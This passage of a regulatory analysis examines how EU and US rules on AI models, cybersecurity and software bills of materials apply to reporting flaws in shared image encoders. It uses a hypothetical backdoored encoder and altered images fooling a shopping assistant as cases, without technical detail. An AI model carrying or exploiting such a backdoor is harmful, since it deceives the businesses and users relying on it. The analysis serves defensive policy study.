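#### The AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, including its architecture, size, licence and input formats. A published image encoder probably isn't a general-purpose model. In its guidelines, the European Commission identifies such models mainly by a large amount of training computation and the ability to generate language, images or video, and an encoder generates none of these.

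If an encoder did qualify, its releaser could avoid most of the paperwork by using a free and open-source licence and publishing the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. It also doesn't cover models whose licence forbids commercial use, so an open-weight model doesn't necessarily count as open-source here.

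The company behind a closed chatbot must document its own model. The information it gives other businesses needn't name the encoder, and the company may protect its trade secrets. For a model with systemic risk, the technical documentation must also explain, where applicable, how the software components feed into each other. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation and must keep it confidential. This is the nearest the Act comes to confidential disclosure of components to a regulator, though a company could probably describe what its encoder does without naming the public model it came from.

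A separate rule covers suppliers of components for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical help the supplier will give. The rule exempts anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Someone who releases an open encoder therefore has no duty under this rule to inform or help the system's provider, even if the encoder is the component most likely to fail.

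Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they don't have to tell other companies that use the same encoder. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet at least some obligations under the Act.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

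The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements on the EU market, including remote processing that a product needs to work. The Act probably applies to a phone app that sends users' pictures to the developer's servers, but it may not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

*SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) states that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and that most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must send a first warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform the affected users.

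A researcher testing an altered picture wouldn't trigger these duties, but a dishonest seller using one on a real shopping assistant might, because the Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a weakness in an encoder. Regulators haven't settled how the definition applies to a model's errors on unusual pictures. The 14-day deadline is also a poor fit for encoders, because it starts only when a fix exists, which could take months.

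From December 2027, manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the product's main components, and give it to the authorities on request. The law requires only this confidential disclosure, not publication, and an SBOM that omits the encoder's weights may still comply.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component and share any software fix it has made. If Exampla discovered the backdoor in Harrier, it would have to tell Northfield, the only party that can repair the public version. But if Northfield had published Harrier for free and made no money from it, no matching rule would require it to tell the other integrators, so they would depend on its goodwill.

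### American commitments and other rules

US federal law has no general requirement to list the components of an AI product. The CISA and G7 documents create no new requirements, though a large customer could write either into a contract. India's cybersecurity agency has also published technical guidelines that cover bills of materials for AI.

In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. That promise could cover an encoder inside a company's product, but not one that the company has only published. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law's definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an ordinary error in reading an image wouldn't count.

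The newest American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The internal team and the directors should also make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

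As Mascellino describes it, the accord doesn't require a company to list its components or warn others about a flawed one. It also appears not to cover an encoder that a company publishes but doesn't use in a frontier model. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could require a confidential list of the components in each frontier model, which the outside auditor would be well placed to check. Even then, an auditor who found the same backdoored encoder at two of the six companies would need permission to tell a third.
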